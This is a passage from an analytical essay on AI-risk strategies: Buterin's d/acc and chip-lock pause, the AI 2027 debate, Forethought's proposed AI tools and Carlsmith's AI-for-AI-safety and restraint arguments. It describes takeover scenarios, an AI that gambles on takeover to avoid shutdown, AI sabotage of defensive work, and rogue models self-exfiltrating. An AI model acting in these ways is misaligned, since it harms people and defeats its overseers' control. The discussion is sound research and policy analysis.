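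Critch's plan requires less of the AI than a pivotal act does. He wants companies to begin with demonstrations by systems weaker than AGI, and no system has to overpower the rest of the world on its first attempt. The exception is detection, which somebody would have to solve, perhaps with AI monitors that people would have to trust. People would also have to trust whoever controls the emitters, though dividing that control among several states makes it harder for one of them to take over.

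In his June post, Critch offers no way to deal with a developer that refuses and has its government's protection. In his April post, he suggests that humanity should have the means to destroy such a developer's hardware, and he would leave the decision to do so to someone other than a rival laboratory.

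## Defensive acceleration

In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a strategy he called differential technological development, in which societies delay harmful technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the harmful ones. The strategy changes the order in which inventions arrive, so it can help even if nobody can prevent an invention permanently. For example, a vaccine is worth far more if it exists before anybody can engineer the matching virus than if it arrives two years later. Toby Ord later endorsed the strategy.

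The strategy has a slow half, delay, and a fast half, protection. In the toy formula, delay lowers N by reducing how many projects can build something dangerous this year. Protection lowers h, the chance that one project's loss of control grows into a catastrophe. Vaccines and secure computers protect people no matter who built the AI or how carelessly, so nobody has to lower N or close down a rival. Defensive acceleration began as the protective half under a new name, with some politics added.

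### What the d stands for

The name comes from Vitalik Buterin, who created the Ethereum blockchain. He published *My techno-optimism* on 27 November 2023, a month after the investor Marc Andreessen's manifesto in praise of technology and markets. A movement called effective accelerationism, or e/acc, was then arguing for technological progress at full speed. Buterin shares much of its enthusiasm and thinks that delaying technology by even a decade would do enormous harm. But he doubts that the profit motive leads people to develop the right technologies, and points out that the ozone layer is recovering because governments agreed to protect it. He called his alternative d/acc, in which the d can stand for defence, decentralisation, democracy or differential.

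Buterin ties defence to democracy partly on geographical grounds. He thinks mountains are a large part of how Switzerland survived while leaving much of its power to the cantons and settling major questions by referendum. His contrasting example is the open Eurasian steppe. Where attack is easy, people need a strong protector, who may then rule them permanently. Technologies that make attack harder could give other places some of the protection the Alps gave Switzerland.

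Buterin also prefers protection to punishment because of his experience with Gitcoin Grants, which funds public projects by matching small donations. When some of the money went to controversial Twitter influencers, he proposed letting people pay to reduce a project's funding. Lots of people hated this. He concluded that dispersed groups are bad at deciding whom to penalise, which is why even democratic organisations often leave such decisions to a central board. Protection avoids this problem because, like a lock, it works without anyone deciding who the offenders are.

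He divides defensive technology into four fields:

- Large-scale physical defence is mostly about infrastructure that keeps working when supply chains break, which he expects to cause most of the deaths in a nuclear war.
- Biological defence includes air filters, ultraviolet lamps that kill airborne germs, tests of wastewater for new diseases, and vaccines that people can take as a nasal spray within a month of an outbreak.
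- Cyber defence covers attacks where everyone can agree who the attacker is. His examples include secure chips in phones and zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove that he is a citizen of a country without revealing which citizen.
- Information defence covers disputes where people do not agree who the attacker is. He likes Community Notes, a system on Twitter that shows readers the corrections that people across the political spectrum approve of, and prediction markets, where people bet on events and the prices serve as forecasts.

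*d/acc*, published on 5 January 2025, explains why he wants decentralisation, defence and acceleration together. Decentralised progress that ignores defence leaves the world open to catastrophe, or to somebody who poses as its protector and keeps control permanently. Centrally controlled defence fails if the centre is itself the danger. As an example, he cites gain-of-function research funded by several governments, which he thinks may have caused the COVID pandemic. Decentralised defence without acceleration is unstable, because whoever cheats and advances in secret gets ahead.

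Buterin tells effective altruists that d/acc is "a re-branding" of differential technology development, with more emphasis on liberal and democratic values. The original idea is Bostrom's and predates the talk of pivotal acts by many years. Buterin is hostile to pivotal acts in the 2023 essay where he renamed it. More recently, in the interview *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era* (Buterin, Dew and Pande, 2026), he has also discussed "sanctuary technology", meaning systems that provide safety and coordination without removing individual freedom.

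### A small group with extreme power

Buterin complains that too many plans to save the world involve giving a small group "extreme and opaque power" and hoping for the best. He had just watched OpenAI's five-person board try to dismiss its chief executive, Sam Altman, without explanation, and give up when the staff threatened to leave. He names the pivotal act, which he describes as a single act by an AI that rearranges the world so that humans remain in charge and defence is easier. He discusses it alongside a proposed multinational consortium to build AGI, which he thinks would naturally become a minimal world government.

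Buterin's practical objection is that people do not trust anyone with such a project. He ran nine polls on three platforms, each asking whether respondents would rather give one possible monopolist (a company, a government or a multinational body) a ten-year lead in advanced AI or delay advanced AI by ten years for everybody. A majority chose delay in all nine, by at least two to one in seven. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, sympathises but notes a large selection effect, since people who follow a cryptocurrency's founder tend to distrust central authority. The polls also did not ask who would enforce the delay, which is at least as hard to enforce as a monopoly. That difficulty drove Yudkowsky to his conclusion.

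The usual alternative to a monopoly is many competing AIs that keep each other in check, but Buterin doubts that this is stable. The Ethereum community has worked for years to stop any one program from dominating its network, and only that deliberate effort brought the share of the leading program, Prysm, from above 70% to below 45%. A superintelligence that improves itself might pull ahead too fast for any such effort to work.

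Buterin favours joining people to their machines. This would begin with tools that keep a person involved at every step, such as an image editor in which artist and AI take turns, and continue through brain-computer interfaces to, perhaps, minds that run on computers. He concedes that without a world government able to find and stop every small group with a few GPUs, somebody will eventually build a superintelligence, and that people using ordinary tools could not hold their own against it. Yudkowsky, who wrote *AGI Ruin*, shares this premise but infers that somebody must stop the other developers, while Buterin infers that everyone must become more capable. But brain interfaces need surgery, trials and years of experience, while a new AI model needs mainly chips and electricity. Buterin's plan works only if AI progress is slow enough for people to keep up, and in 2023 he proposed almost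 nothing to slow it.

### Liability, and a button in reserve

Critics from AI safety told Buterin that if AGI is three years away and superintelligence another three, there is no time to rebuild the world's defences, and someone also has to slow down the dangerous work. He calls this the most compelling objection he received. In *d/acc* he admits that his first essay offered only "vague appeals" against building risky superintelligence, and he asks what regulation he would support if the risk were high and the deadline perhaps five years away.

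He is wary of rules that fit only the present. California's SB-1047 bill would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train, and soon afterwards the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a leading model for a reported $6 million. He also thinks the most likely source of a catastrophe is a military, which governments normally exempt from their own rules.

Buterin's first proposal is liability, which would let victims sue for the damage an AI does. He would start with users, because they decide what the AI is for, and this would reward developers for making tools that follow a user's intentions. Some users are poor or anonymous, so he would also hold liable the companies that develop models or run them as a service. His most original suggestion is to include the owners of hijacked equipment. If a rogue AI broke into a company's servers and used them in a catastrophe, the company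 would owe damages, so it would have a reason to secure its servers beforehand. This lowers h without any central plan. The weakness of liability is that a penalty stops growing once it bankrupts the defendant, and after a big enough disaster there might be no courts. Liability would therefore work mainly through the smaller incidents that come first, and Buterin concedes that it would not cover militaries.

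If liability turned out to be too weak, he would build a way to cut the world's available computing power by about 90–99% for one or two years at a critical moment. He calls this a soft pause. Governments could get part of the way by requiring owners to register their hardware and verify its location. He then describes a more advanced version:

1. Manufacturers put a trusted chip into every piece of industrial-scale AI hardware they make, though not into consumer devices.
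2. Each week the hardware needs fresh digital signatures from three major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties.
3. All three must sign. If any of them declines, the hardware stops.
4. The signatures are the same for every machine, so nobody can authorise one data centre without authorising all of them.

The fourth step addresses a weakness of ordinary shutdown orders, which is that a government can quietly exempt its own army. With signatures of this kind, exempting the army would exempt every rival too. Buterin adds that limiting the scheme to industrial hardware avoids putting kill switches in laptops or coercing small countries, and that the ability to shut hardware down would do developers little harm until someone used it.

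He leaves several difficulties open. The machine runs only while three bodies keep signing, so any one of them can halt most of the world's AI by withholding its signature, or could demand something in return for it. Chips made before the scheme have no lock. If the stock of industrial chips doubles every year and old chips keep running, it takes about three years and four months from the first locked chip to bring 90% of computing power under control, and more than six and a half years to reach 99%. With a deadline five years away, manufacturers would have to start almost at once, or governments would have to rely on registration for the older machines.

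A country that refuses to take part poses a more awkward problem. If a country with 5% of the world's computing power makes its own chips without locks, and everyone else loses 99% of theirs, the total falls by 94%, which is within Buterin's target. But the country that refused, which would normally be far behind with its 5%, now has about five times as much computing power as the rest of the world combined.

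### Does the pause bring back the old plan?

Like "burn all GPUs", the soft pause would disable most of the world's AI chips so that rivals cannot build a dangerous system. In the toy formula, this lowers N for a time. Buterin's version is reversible and destroys nothing. It also stops the people who trigger it along with everyone else, so they cannot use it to gain a lead. This last difference seems the most important, because much of what Critch feared from a laboratory's plan came from the laboratory's wish to win. Buterin likewise rejects Leopold Aschenbrenner's proposal that the United States race to a decisive advantage and then force China to accept limits on its computers. He prefers that any limits apply equally to everyone.

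States and manufacturers would consent in advance, and a developer who buys locked chips would know about the lock, but nobody would ask him on the day of the pause. Treaties and contracts normally include promises that can be enforced later, and such a promise is much closer to consent than a raid by nanomachines. But it would still be used to make other people stop, so d/acc did bring back the aim of stopping developers, under conditions that Critch could probably accept. Buterin treats the pause as a temporary stopgap because he expects that a laptop can do whatever a supercomputer could do about five years earlier.

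By the toy numbers, he is right not to rely on it. If the ten projects halt for two years and then resume unchanged, the ten-year risk falls only from 92% to about 87%. If people use the two years to lower h from 50% to 10%, it falls to about 33%. He says that a year of "wartime mode" can be worth a hundred years of complacent work. The value of the pause depends on this guess about how people behave under pressure.

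### The argument over AI 2027

Buterin argues most fully for defence in *My response to AI 2027* (2025), a reply to a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025. In the scenario's worse ending, the United States races China, and a misaligned AI called Consensus-1 comes to control the world. In mid-2030 it releases a dozen slow and silent biological weapons in major cities, triggers them with a chemical spray, and sends drones after the survivors. Buterin objects that only the attacker benefits from new technology in this ending, even though the scenario has medicine curing cancer and ageing by 2029. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover the prairies with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can fit buildings with sensors, lamps and filters.

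Buterin roughly estimates that better air might cut disease transmission by a factor of 4, immediate warning of infection by 3, and a mild boost to the immune system of the airways by 1.5. Multiplied together, these give 18. He puts the total at 10 to 20 and says this is enough to stop every existing airborne disease, even measles. A disease's R0 is the average number of people one infected person infects when nobody is immune, and an outbreak dies away once the effective number falls below 1. Epidemiologists commonly put the R0 of measles at 12 to 18. An 18-fold cut brings that to 1 or below, but a 10-fold cut leaves it between 1.2 and 1.8, so measles would still spread. His claim therefore holds only near the top of his range, though he says these figures are far from the best achievable. It also covers only existing diseases, and someone designing a weapon could test it against the filters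 first.

Buterin grants that a biological war against a superintelligence would be extremely dangerous whatever people did. He claims only that an attack would probably fail in part, and that this prospect would deter an AI that has a comfortable position to lose. The argument does not cover an AI with nothing to lose. According to *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world*, an AI that wants to survive and expects its operators to shut it down has reason to gamble on even a small chance of takeover. Deterrence is therefore weakest against the most desperate AIs. However, these would often be weaker systems, which ordinary defences have the best chance of stopping, and their failed attempts would warn everyone else.

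Buterin's defences work only if three conditions are met. First, local authorities must run physical security, and the leading AI must not control them all. Second, that AI must be unable to hack everyone's defences at once. Third, it must not persuade people that defending themselves is pointless or criminal. For the second condition, he relies on defenders eventually gaining the advantage in software. An attacker with the only superhuman bug finder would find many holes, but if everyone has one, developers can find the holes before they release the program. Until then, early access for defenders matters. For the third condition, he wants people to have an AI on their own devices that is loyal to them and warns them of manipulation. He thinks it may be enough at first for politicians, officials and key programmers to have one.

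Kokotajlo replied to Buterin in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025). He agreed that hostility to open-source AI and plans for a single AI hegemon carry risks, and that a real conflict would probably be messier than his scenario. He disagreed with Buterin's slogan that defence should armour the sheep and not hunt down all the wolves. He wrote that armour is better where it is available, but that societies hunt murderers because nobody can make everyone's body murder-proof. He thinks the same applies to superintelligence, so the most powerful AIs at any given time have to be aligned, though weaker ones may not need to be.

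### Can defence keep up?

The offence-defence balance is how easy it is to attack compared with defending. The general worry about d/acc is that AI may tilt this balance towards offence, perhaps so far that no amount of funding for defence restores it. The balance depends on several things that can vary separately, though people on both sides often treat it as a single fact.

How well a defence works depends partly on how many times the attacker can try. If a defence stops 99% of attacks, an attacker who tries a hundred times still has a 63% chance of getting through. Three independent defences that each stop only 90% do better. An attack gets past all three once in a thousand tries on average, so an attacker with a hundred tries has about a 10% chance. Buterin's filters, tests and immune boosts are layers in this sense. The calculation no longer holds if one failure disables all the layers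 together, for example if a single company supplies them all and the AI controls that company. His three conditions mostly require the layers to stay independent.

Another is whether the defender must wait to see the attack. *Offense / Defense balance in AI safety*, by the campaign group PauseAI, points out that a virus copies itself while somebody has to manufacture and distribute each dose of vaccine. This is a good argument against relying on vaccines alone, but it applies much less to air filters and lamps, which people install beforehand and which need no information about the virus. PauseAI also argues that a far more intelligent AI might use technologies that nobody can imagine, such as self-replicating nanobots. Abram Demski, an alignment researcher, similarly commented on Kokotajlo's post that a superintelligence would probably choose a better method than any that Buterin had refuted.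 Buterin cannot answer this with a list of devices. He can only say that defenders will have access to unfamiliar technology too, so the argument again depends on how far ahead the attacker is.

In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Buterin explained why the size of an AI's lead depends on whether growth is accelerating. If two AIs both double in capability every six months and one is six months ahead, the leader stays exactly twice as capable. If the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the gap widens. When the leader has 2 units of capability, the follower has 1. Four and a half months later, the leader has 8 and the follower still has less than 2. In the worst case, the first AI to make a sudden jump finds every later improvement before anyone else. Buterin accepts that defence is unrealistic in a world like that.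 In his reply to AI 2027, he says defence fails precisely when one actor gets very far ahead and nobody else even roughly keeps up, and he concludes that people should prevent such leads.

Kokotajlo thinks a six-month gap between the leading company and its rivals would probably be too long. He would be more hopeful if several companies stayed within three months of the leader, but he expects aligning an AI to delay a company by longer than that. Tom Davidson, another researcher in the thread, replied that a hostile AI would need years to build physical infrastructure, so a rival six months behind could still act in time. They seem to disagree because Kokotajlo is worried about an AI outwitting people, which could take days, while Davidson is thinking about factories and drones, which take longer to build. A six-month gap matters a great deal if an attack needs only software and persuasion.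 If it needs an army, Davidson is probably right, and defences in computing and information deserve priority over the rest.

Another problem is who would build the defences. Demski noted that in the scenario all the best AIs belong to one coalition, which could fail to invent the crucial defence or produce a poor version of it. Davidson suggested that the AI company's staff could ask their AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects, ask human experts for their own 50, and treat a striking omission from the AI's list as a sign of sabotage. Kokotajlo doubted that anybody would notice, or that those who noticed could convince the others. He said that OpenAI, similarly, does not pioneer the reforms that would best limit its own power, and the public does not treat this as proof of bad intentions. Lukas Finnveden answered that a company's entire staff has far more influence over its AI than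 a few non-profits have over OpenAI. Kokotajlo accepted this for a company whose staff were united in suspicion, but he had been imagining one whose leaders trusted the AI.

This exchange shows that d/acc still depends on solving the alignment problem in the most extreme cases. If only a superintelligence can invent the defences, somebody has to trust it, and Buterin's argument requires the second-strongest AI to be loyal to people. His case is much stronger for defences that engineers can build today with ordinary tools, which need to be in place before the dangerous period starts.

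### What if there is only one try?

Buterin's optimism rests partly on history. One generation of technology often causes a problem, such as smog or acid rain, and the next solves it if people make the effort. But in all these cases people saw the harm and survived to respond over decades. In 2025, Yudkowsky commented that he did not think defenders prepare even when warned. Some people had developed delusions after long conversations with chatbots, and he asked why nobody had already built an AI that could talk them out of it. He added that after COVID governments had not even closed gain-of-function laboratories, let alone invested massively in defences. These examples concern what people choose to do and leave open whether defence is possible, but supporters of a plan that depends on unusual foresight need to explain where that foresight will come from.

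The most serious objection comes from Nielsen, who thinks d/acc is a good start but not nearly sufficient. He worries about "recipes for ruin", technologies that could destroy civilisation and are trivial to make once someone knows how. In his related vulnerable world hypothesis, Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn that may contain a black one, a technology that by default destroys whoever invents it. Nielsen says d/acc seems very sensible if no such recipe exists. If one does, he thinks the only sensible protection is probably not to discover it, and d/acc offers no way to ensure that. In the toy formula, a recipe for ruin puts h close to 1 and lets N grow to include anyone with a laptop.

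Buterin's reply to AI 2027 deals with this only indirectly. He says that discussions of the vulnerable world often assume a single power that watches everyone, which cannot work while several powers compete, and that a hostile AI could take over the surveillance system and use it to attack. He therefore wants more of the work to go into making the world less vulnerable. His warning about surveillance is sound, but it does not show that the world can be made safe against every dangerous discovery. Nobody knows what future discoveries will make possible, so argument alone cannot settle the question. Defensive work is worth doing either way, but it can be the whole plan only if the world can be made safe. By 2025 Buterin no longer treated it as the whole plan. He wrote that superintelligence in ten years is less risky than in three, and that a treaty on the most advanced hardware is probably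 the least intrusive way to slow it. He insists that such a treaty must not exempt militaries, and notes that some of the technology for securing hardware would also help inspectors verify compliance.

### Paying for protection

Nielsen also argues that safety is partly a public good, meaning that people benefit whether or not they pay, and markets supply too little of it. The makers of the COVID vaccines captured almost none of the value they created, and he thinks the world would be better off in the long run if they had earned ten times as much. Buterin's first essay urged developers to build profitable things but choose them carefully, a more attractive message than "stop". Nielsen asked how anyone would change the market so that the careful choice is profitable.

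Entrepreneur First, a company that helps people found start-ups, runs a programme called def/acc. The name keeps Buterin's emphasis on defence but drops his emphasis on spreading power. Start-ups suit some of his four fields better than others. A bank will pay for software that keeps hackers out because it loses money if they get in. Clean air on a bus protects every passenger, so no single passenger has much reason to pay for it. Investors will tend to fund defences like the bank's software, so a programme like this leaves public goods like clean air to others.

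Buterin's second essay proposes two remedies. The first is liability for hijacked equipment, which would create paying customers because every owner would want protection. The second is a method of funding public goods that he calls deep funding. Jurors answer small comparative questions, such as whether project A or project B contributed more to some result, because people are bad at large ones. In a study he cites, people offered about $80 to save birds whether there were 2,000 of them or 200,000. Anyone may then submit an AI model that estimates the remaining comparisons, and the system combines the models whose estimates best match the jurors' answers. The scheme could divide money more fairly and be harder to corrupt. But donors or taxpayers would still have to provide the money, and most of what Nielsen called undersupplied is undersupplied because they do not.

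### The five questions for d/acc

Buterin's proposals give such different answers that they are best kept apart.

| | Defensive technology | Liability rules | Soft pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts? | Engineers, funders, local authorities | Legislatures and courts | Chip makers and three international bodies |
| Do those affected consent? | Mostly, since users adopt it themselves | As far as they consent to other laws | States agree beforehand; developers have no say on the day |
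| What changes? | h | h, and p if developers take more care | N, for a year or two |
| What must the AI do? | Find software bugs, detect infections, warn of manipulation | Nothing | Nothing |
| What happens to a developer who refuses? | Nothing, but his AI does less damage | He pays, if a court can reach him | His chips stop, unless they have no lock |

Only the first column is new compared with the plans of 2022, and it worsens the other two variables. Buterin wants advanced AI to spread so that no single owner gets far ahead, although he does not call faster progress good merely because it is open source. Wider access raises N, the number of dangerous projects. If defensive work cuts h from 50% to 10% while N grows from ten to fifty, the yearly risk stays at about 22%. He could reply that h would not fall at all without wider access, because everyone else would be defenceless if a monopolist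 failed. Both effects are real, but nobody has measured which is larger.

Buterin's proposal is still weak against developers who refuse to cooperate. Pure defence is unusual in not requiring their cooperation. It works as well against a secret military project as against a careless company, provided that the project's AI is not too far ahead. The soft pause requires a great deal of cooperation from these developers, or at least from whoever makes their chips, and a state with its own chip factories can decline. For such a state, the proposal depends on the treaty, and Buterin does not say what the other parties should do if that state never signs.

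## Existential security and AI labour for safety

Buterin's air filters and his two-year pause would both lower the risk, but he did not say how low it should go or how long it should stay there. Toby Ord had proposed a standard in *The Precipice* (2020), existential security, which requires existential risk to be low and to stay low. Ord put the risk for the coming century at about one in six, counting engineered pandemics and nuclear war as well as AI. He wants humanity to reach existential security before it decides what to do with its long future. That involves surviving the present dangers and building norms and institutions that keep later dangers from growing as large.

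Keeping the risk low is harder than lowering it. In the toy formula, ten projects in the sturdier world carry a yearly risk of 4.9%, down from 22%. Over ten years that adds up to 39%, and over fifty years to 92%, which the original ten projects reach in ten years. Cutting the yearly risk to a fifth therefore only gives people about five times as long before reaching the same total risk. A world that a pivotal act has reduced to one project does somewhat better, at 2.5% a year, but it still has a 72% chance of catastrophe within fifty years.

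The long run looks better only if the risk keeps falling. If the 4.9% falls by a tenth every year, the total risk over all future years is about 39%. If it halves every year, the total is about 9%. In Ord's own illustration, humanity would last another hundred centuries on average at a steady risk of 1% per century. If that risk instead falls by a tenth each century, humanity has a better than 90% chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe. He thinks keeping the risk falling may be easier than it sounds, because a good institution goes on reducing risk long after its founders have gone, and because the supply of new dangers may run out.

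The goal of existential security doesn't rule out any particular way of reaching it. A pivotal act that permanently ended the acute risk period would bring the world closer to it, and so would a treaty that everyone obeyed. Few people object to the goal, so the term is much easier to use in public than "burn all GPUs". But a plan for existential security can still include stopping other developers, so one has to look at what its proponents would do.

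### Tools that arrive before the danger

Two papers published on 14 March 2025 proposed using AI to reduce the danger from AI. One was *AI Tools for Existential Security*, which Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt wrote for Forethought, a research organisation that studies how society can get through the arrival of advanced AI. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt call rapid AI progress the greatest driver of existential risk today, but argue that some applications of AI could lower that risk a good deal.

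They sort the promising applications into three clusters. Epistemic tools help people see what is coming, for example through forecasts, fact-checking or help with hard moral questions. Coordination tools help groups reach agreements and trust each other to keep them, for example through automated negotiation and treaty inspection. Risk-targeted tools deal directly with a particular danger. These include automated AI safety research, screening that stops people from synthesising new pandemic viruses, and stronger information security, which would make it harder to steal powerful models and harder for a rogue model to copy itself out. The clusters follow the steps of dealing with any danger, which are noticing it, agreeing on a response and carrying it out.

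Forethought describes four ways to make a chosen application arrive sooner:

1. Collect the data that a model would learn from, and devise ways to grade its work. Researchers could save their working notes and conversations as well as their finished papers, so that later models can learn how the work is done. A good test also gives developers a target, and sometimes lets a system improve automatically, as the Go program AlphaGo did by playing against itself.
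2. Build better software around existing models, which can raise their performance on one task well above what the bare model achieves. The next generation of models may make this work obsolete, but it can still be worth doing if the boost comes at a critical time.
3. Persuade company leaders and governments to spend computing power on the application. As AI takes over research, the speed of progress in a field will depend more and more on how much computing power somebody gives it.
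4. Remove obstacles that have nothing to do with AI, such as a poor interface, worries about privacy, or institutions that are not ready to use the tool.

The case for this effort depends on the order in which dangers and countermeasures arrive. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a widely available model becomes able to design a pandemic virus in month 18, that screening good enough to catch such designs arrives in month 22, and that each month without screening carries a 2% chance of a catastrophic release. The four-month gap then carries a 7.8% risk. Speeding up the screening by four months removes that risk, and speeding it up by one month lowers it to 5.9%, but a ten-month speed-up is no better than a four-month one. If the gap were three years long, the same four months would lower the risk only from about 52% to about 48%. Speeding up a countermeasure therefore helps most when it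 would otherwise have come slightly too late, and whoever chooses the projects has to guess which countermeasures those are.

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt doubt that anyone could bring a key application forward by decades. The gain may be only weeks or months for popular and profitable applications, but could be many months or even years for those that are hard to envisage or that few customers would pay for. In Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), they concede that an early investment may replace work that some company would have done anyway, that automation may later make the same work much easier, and that a tool built for today's models may not work with next year's. They answer that a temporary speed-up can still be worthwhile if it comes at the right moment. They would also choose applications that the market neglects, and prefer things like good datasets,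 which stay useful for longer than a program written for one model.

They recommend that about 30% of people in the existential risk field focus on such tools now, and they think it could make sense for more than half to do so by the time the tools matter greatly. One reader suggested closer to 5%. He argued that companies will build forecasting and negotiation tools anyway, because politicians and executives would pay for good ones, so people who worry about existential risk should concentrate on automating safety research, which has fewer customers. Cotton-Barratt argued that even a short speed-up could matter, and that whoever leads the AI race has an obvious interest in safety research too. Neither figure comes from a calculation, but the ordering argument gives some support to the lower one, because it favours only applications where a few months change the order.

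### What "unilaterally" means here

Forethought says that people can often speed up helpful applications "unilaterally", while delaying dangerous capabilities may need consensus. In the 2022 dispute, the main objection to the pivotal act was that it was unilateral, but Forethought treats acting unilaterally as an advantage. According to its appendices, slowing down a technology is somewhat adversarial, because many people want it and lose something when it comes late. It is also hard, because one breakthrough anywhere is enough to end the delay, and when one investor drops out another can step in. Speeding up a technology is easier and less adversarial, and people can start without waiting for others to agree.

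This differs from the pivotal act because a person who compiles a dataset alone does nothing to anyone else and so needs nobody's consent. Yudkowsky's difficulty is that a single careless project is enough to destroy the world, but a single careful project is also enough to invent a protective tool, which is an advantage for its builder.

But a tool that is harmless to build can still be used to do harm. Forethought's list includes AI systems that governments might empower to enforce parts of a treaty. Forethought also warns that coordination tools could help a small clique gain and keep power, and that tools for making binding commitments could lead to a race to extort others with credible threats. Nobody needs permission to build these tools, even though the people they are later used on may have good reason to object. Buterin tries to address this in d/acc by favouring tools that spread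 power. The appendices describe Forethought's programme as def/acc narrowed to AI and aimed more at existential security than at defending society in general.

### Two feedback loops

The other paper of that day, *AI for AI safety*, is by Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who now works at Anthropic. It covers only the danger that people lose control of AI systems. Carlsmith considers any strategy that relies on AI labour to reduce that danger and does not first need human researchers to make a radical breakthrough in alignment. He asks how that labour could strengthen three "security factors". Safety progress is the ability to develop more capable AIs safely. Risk evaluation is the ability to tell how dangerous a given step would be. Capability restraint is the ability to hold development back, or steer it, when safety requires this.

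Carlsmith describes two feedback loops. In the capabilities loop, better AIs help build even better ones, possibly so fast that people lose control. In the safety loop, people use the AIs they can already handle to strengthen the security factors. This lets them handle more capable AIs, which help strengthen those factors further. He wants the safety loop to outpace or restrain the capabilities loop.

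A numerical example, again with invented figures, shows how these differ. Suppose the most capable AI that a developer has built scores 10 on some scale, and the most capable one it could handle safely would score 12. If its AIs improve by 10% a month and its safety methods by 5%, the AIs pass the safe limit in about four months. If restraint keeps the AIs' improvement down to 4% a month, they never pass it. A temporary halt delays the crossing by longer than the halt itself. Suppose the developer stops improving its AIs for six months, and its safety methods meanwhile advance by only 2% a month because no better AIs arrive to help. If the old rates then resume, the AIs reach the limit about twelve and a half months after the start of the halt, which is eight and a half months later than they would have without it. But the developer still crosses the limit, because its AIs again improve faster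 than its safety methods.

Carlsmith thinks the best time to use restraint is the "sweet spot", when AIs are capable enough to improve the security factors radically but cannot disempower humanity, given the precautions people have taken. Before the sweet spot, a pause mainly gives time for human labour. After it, people have to work with AIs that could take over and rely on them not wanting to. The resulting strategy has five steps: reach the sweet spot, stay there as long as possible, get the AIs to do useful safety work, do a great deal of it, and, as he puts it, "Hopefully things are a lot better after that."

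He acknowledges that there may be no sweet spot, that AI progress may pass through it in weeks, or that people may fail to get good safety work out of the AIs during it. He also warns against saving all restraint for the last moment. Early efforts give governments and companies practice at slowing down together, and anyone who promises to race until the last moment and then slow down should expect people to doubt the promise.

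The view that there is no sweet spot is close to Yudkowsky's claim that there is no weak pivotal act. On both views, any AI strong enough to save the world is strong enough to destroy it. Carlsmith's version leaves more room for a sweet spot to exist. Whether an AI can overpower humanity depends partly on how well people have secured their computers and laboratories, so better precautions raise the upper edge of the sweet spot, and weaker AIs can help build them. The lower edge can also differ from task to task. An AI might be able to help rivals reach an agreement before it can do alignment research. Neither possibility helps much if, as Yudkowsky assumed, a single task has to save the world by itself.

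### A thousand cuts, some of them old

Carlsmith says that thinking about discrete pivotal acts can mislead people. The improvements that save the world might come from a very large number of undramatic actions by many different agents, which he suggests calling a "pivotal act by a thousand cuts". He credits the point to Christiano and also refers to Critch. Like Critch's pivotal process, this plan has the scale of a pivotal act without the single actor. But Critch's example needed institutions to install emitters according to a common design, whereas many of the actions Carlsmith describes, such as finding software bugs or testing models for dangerous abilities, are useful even if nobody does the others.

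Several of the uses of AI that Carlsmith proposes would have been familiar in 2022. For capability restraint, he lists AI advice that makes developers more cautious, AI help in striking deals, monitoring devices on chips, and "offensive cyber techniques for shutting down dangerous projects". He says that if enforcement went as far as direct military action, AIs could obviously play a role in the armed forces involved, though in a footnote he calls this one of the scariest applications of AI for safety. Critch's list of the forceful plans he objected to began with hacking into competitors' computers, and Herd expected a moderately powerful AGI to stop rival projects in the same way. Carlsmith gives offensive cyber techniques one line in a long list and does not say who would use them. His advice could be followed by a laboratory that does only alignment research or by a government that attacks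 a foreign data centre.

### Brakes, and what stands behind them

Carlsmith discusses restraint at length in a later essay, the tenth in the same series, speaking for himself and not for Anthropic. He argues that if humanity survives only by slowing down in some realistic cases, anyone who opposes every way of slowing down is planning to die in those cases. He therefore wants people to develop the ability to slow down even if they are unsure whether they will need it.

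He disputes the common assumption that two rival countries are bound to race. In his example, the country that reaches superintelligence first faces a 50% chance of extinction and otherwise gets a world on its own terms. If its rival wins, the chance of extinction is 60%, and otherwise the world is on the rival's terms. If both go slowly, the chance is 10%, and otherwise the outcome is somewhere in between. The probabilities are his, but the following values are invented for illustration: extinction is worth 0, a world on one's own terms 1, an outcome in between 0.75 and a world on the rival's terms 0.5. Against a rival who rushes, winning the race is worth 0.5 and letting the rival win is worth 0.2, so it is better to rush. Against a rival who goes slowly, rushing is still worth 0.5, but going slowly is worth 0.675.

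Each country should therefore do whatever it expects the other to do. Game theorists call this situation a stag hunt. In a prisoner's dilemma, rushing would be better whatever the other country did. Expectations can therefore be self-fulfilling, and Carlsmith thinks a country makes cheating more likely by announcing that its opponent will certainly cheat. But a country that valued the mixed world below about 0.56 would rush whatever its rival did. He acknowledges that a country whose leaders do not believe in the risk of extinction might do the same, and such leaders would not want an agreement.

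An agreement also has to hold up if a participant expels the inspectors and starts building again. Carlsmith says that in this case the threat of cyber or physical attack may need to play a "backstop role". Signatories might build their approved data centres in places that are easy to strike, to make the threat credible. He expects such threats to matter more if one coalition has to press another into restraint, and warns that this raises the risk of war between great powers. Yudkowsky had asked Critch what violence a gentler plan would use on countries that refused. Carlsmith's essay comes close to answering this directly, as part of a case for cooperation.

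Controlling chips would not work indefinitely. Carlsmith cites an estimate that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. If a leading developer pauses and a secret project with a tenth of its computing power continues at that rate, the secret project catches up in a little over two years, or in about four and a half years if it has a hundredth of the computing power. He thinks restrictions on computing could hold for a few years, perhaps longer, but he is much less hopeful about decades. Inspectors would struggle to find a small group of people who are only thinking about algorithms, and a surveillance system that could reliably find them would itself be frightening.

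He also considers the risk of waiting. If other dangers carry an existential risk of 0.1% a year, and a safe superintelligence would remove them, then another year's delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk from AI by more than 0.1 percentage points. He thinks delay could easily achieve this for at least several years. He worries more that restraint may concentrate power, especially if one country or coalition, even a democratic one, enforces it through AI-powered military dominance. He also worries that democratic countries may lose their lead to authoritarian ones.

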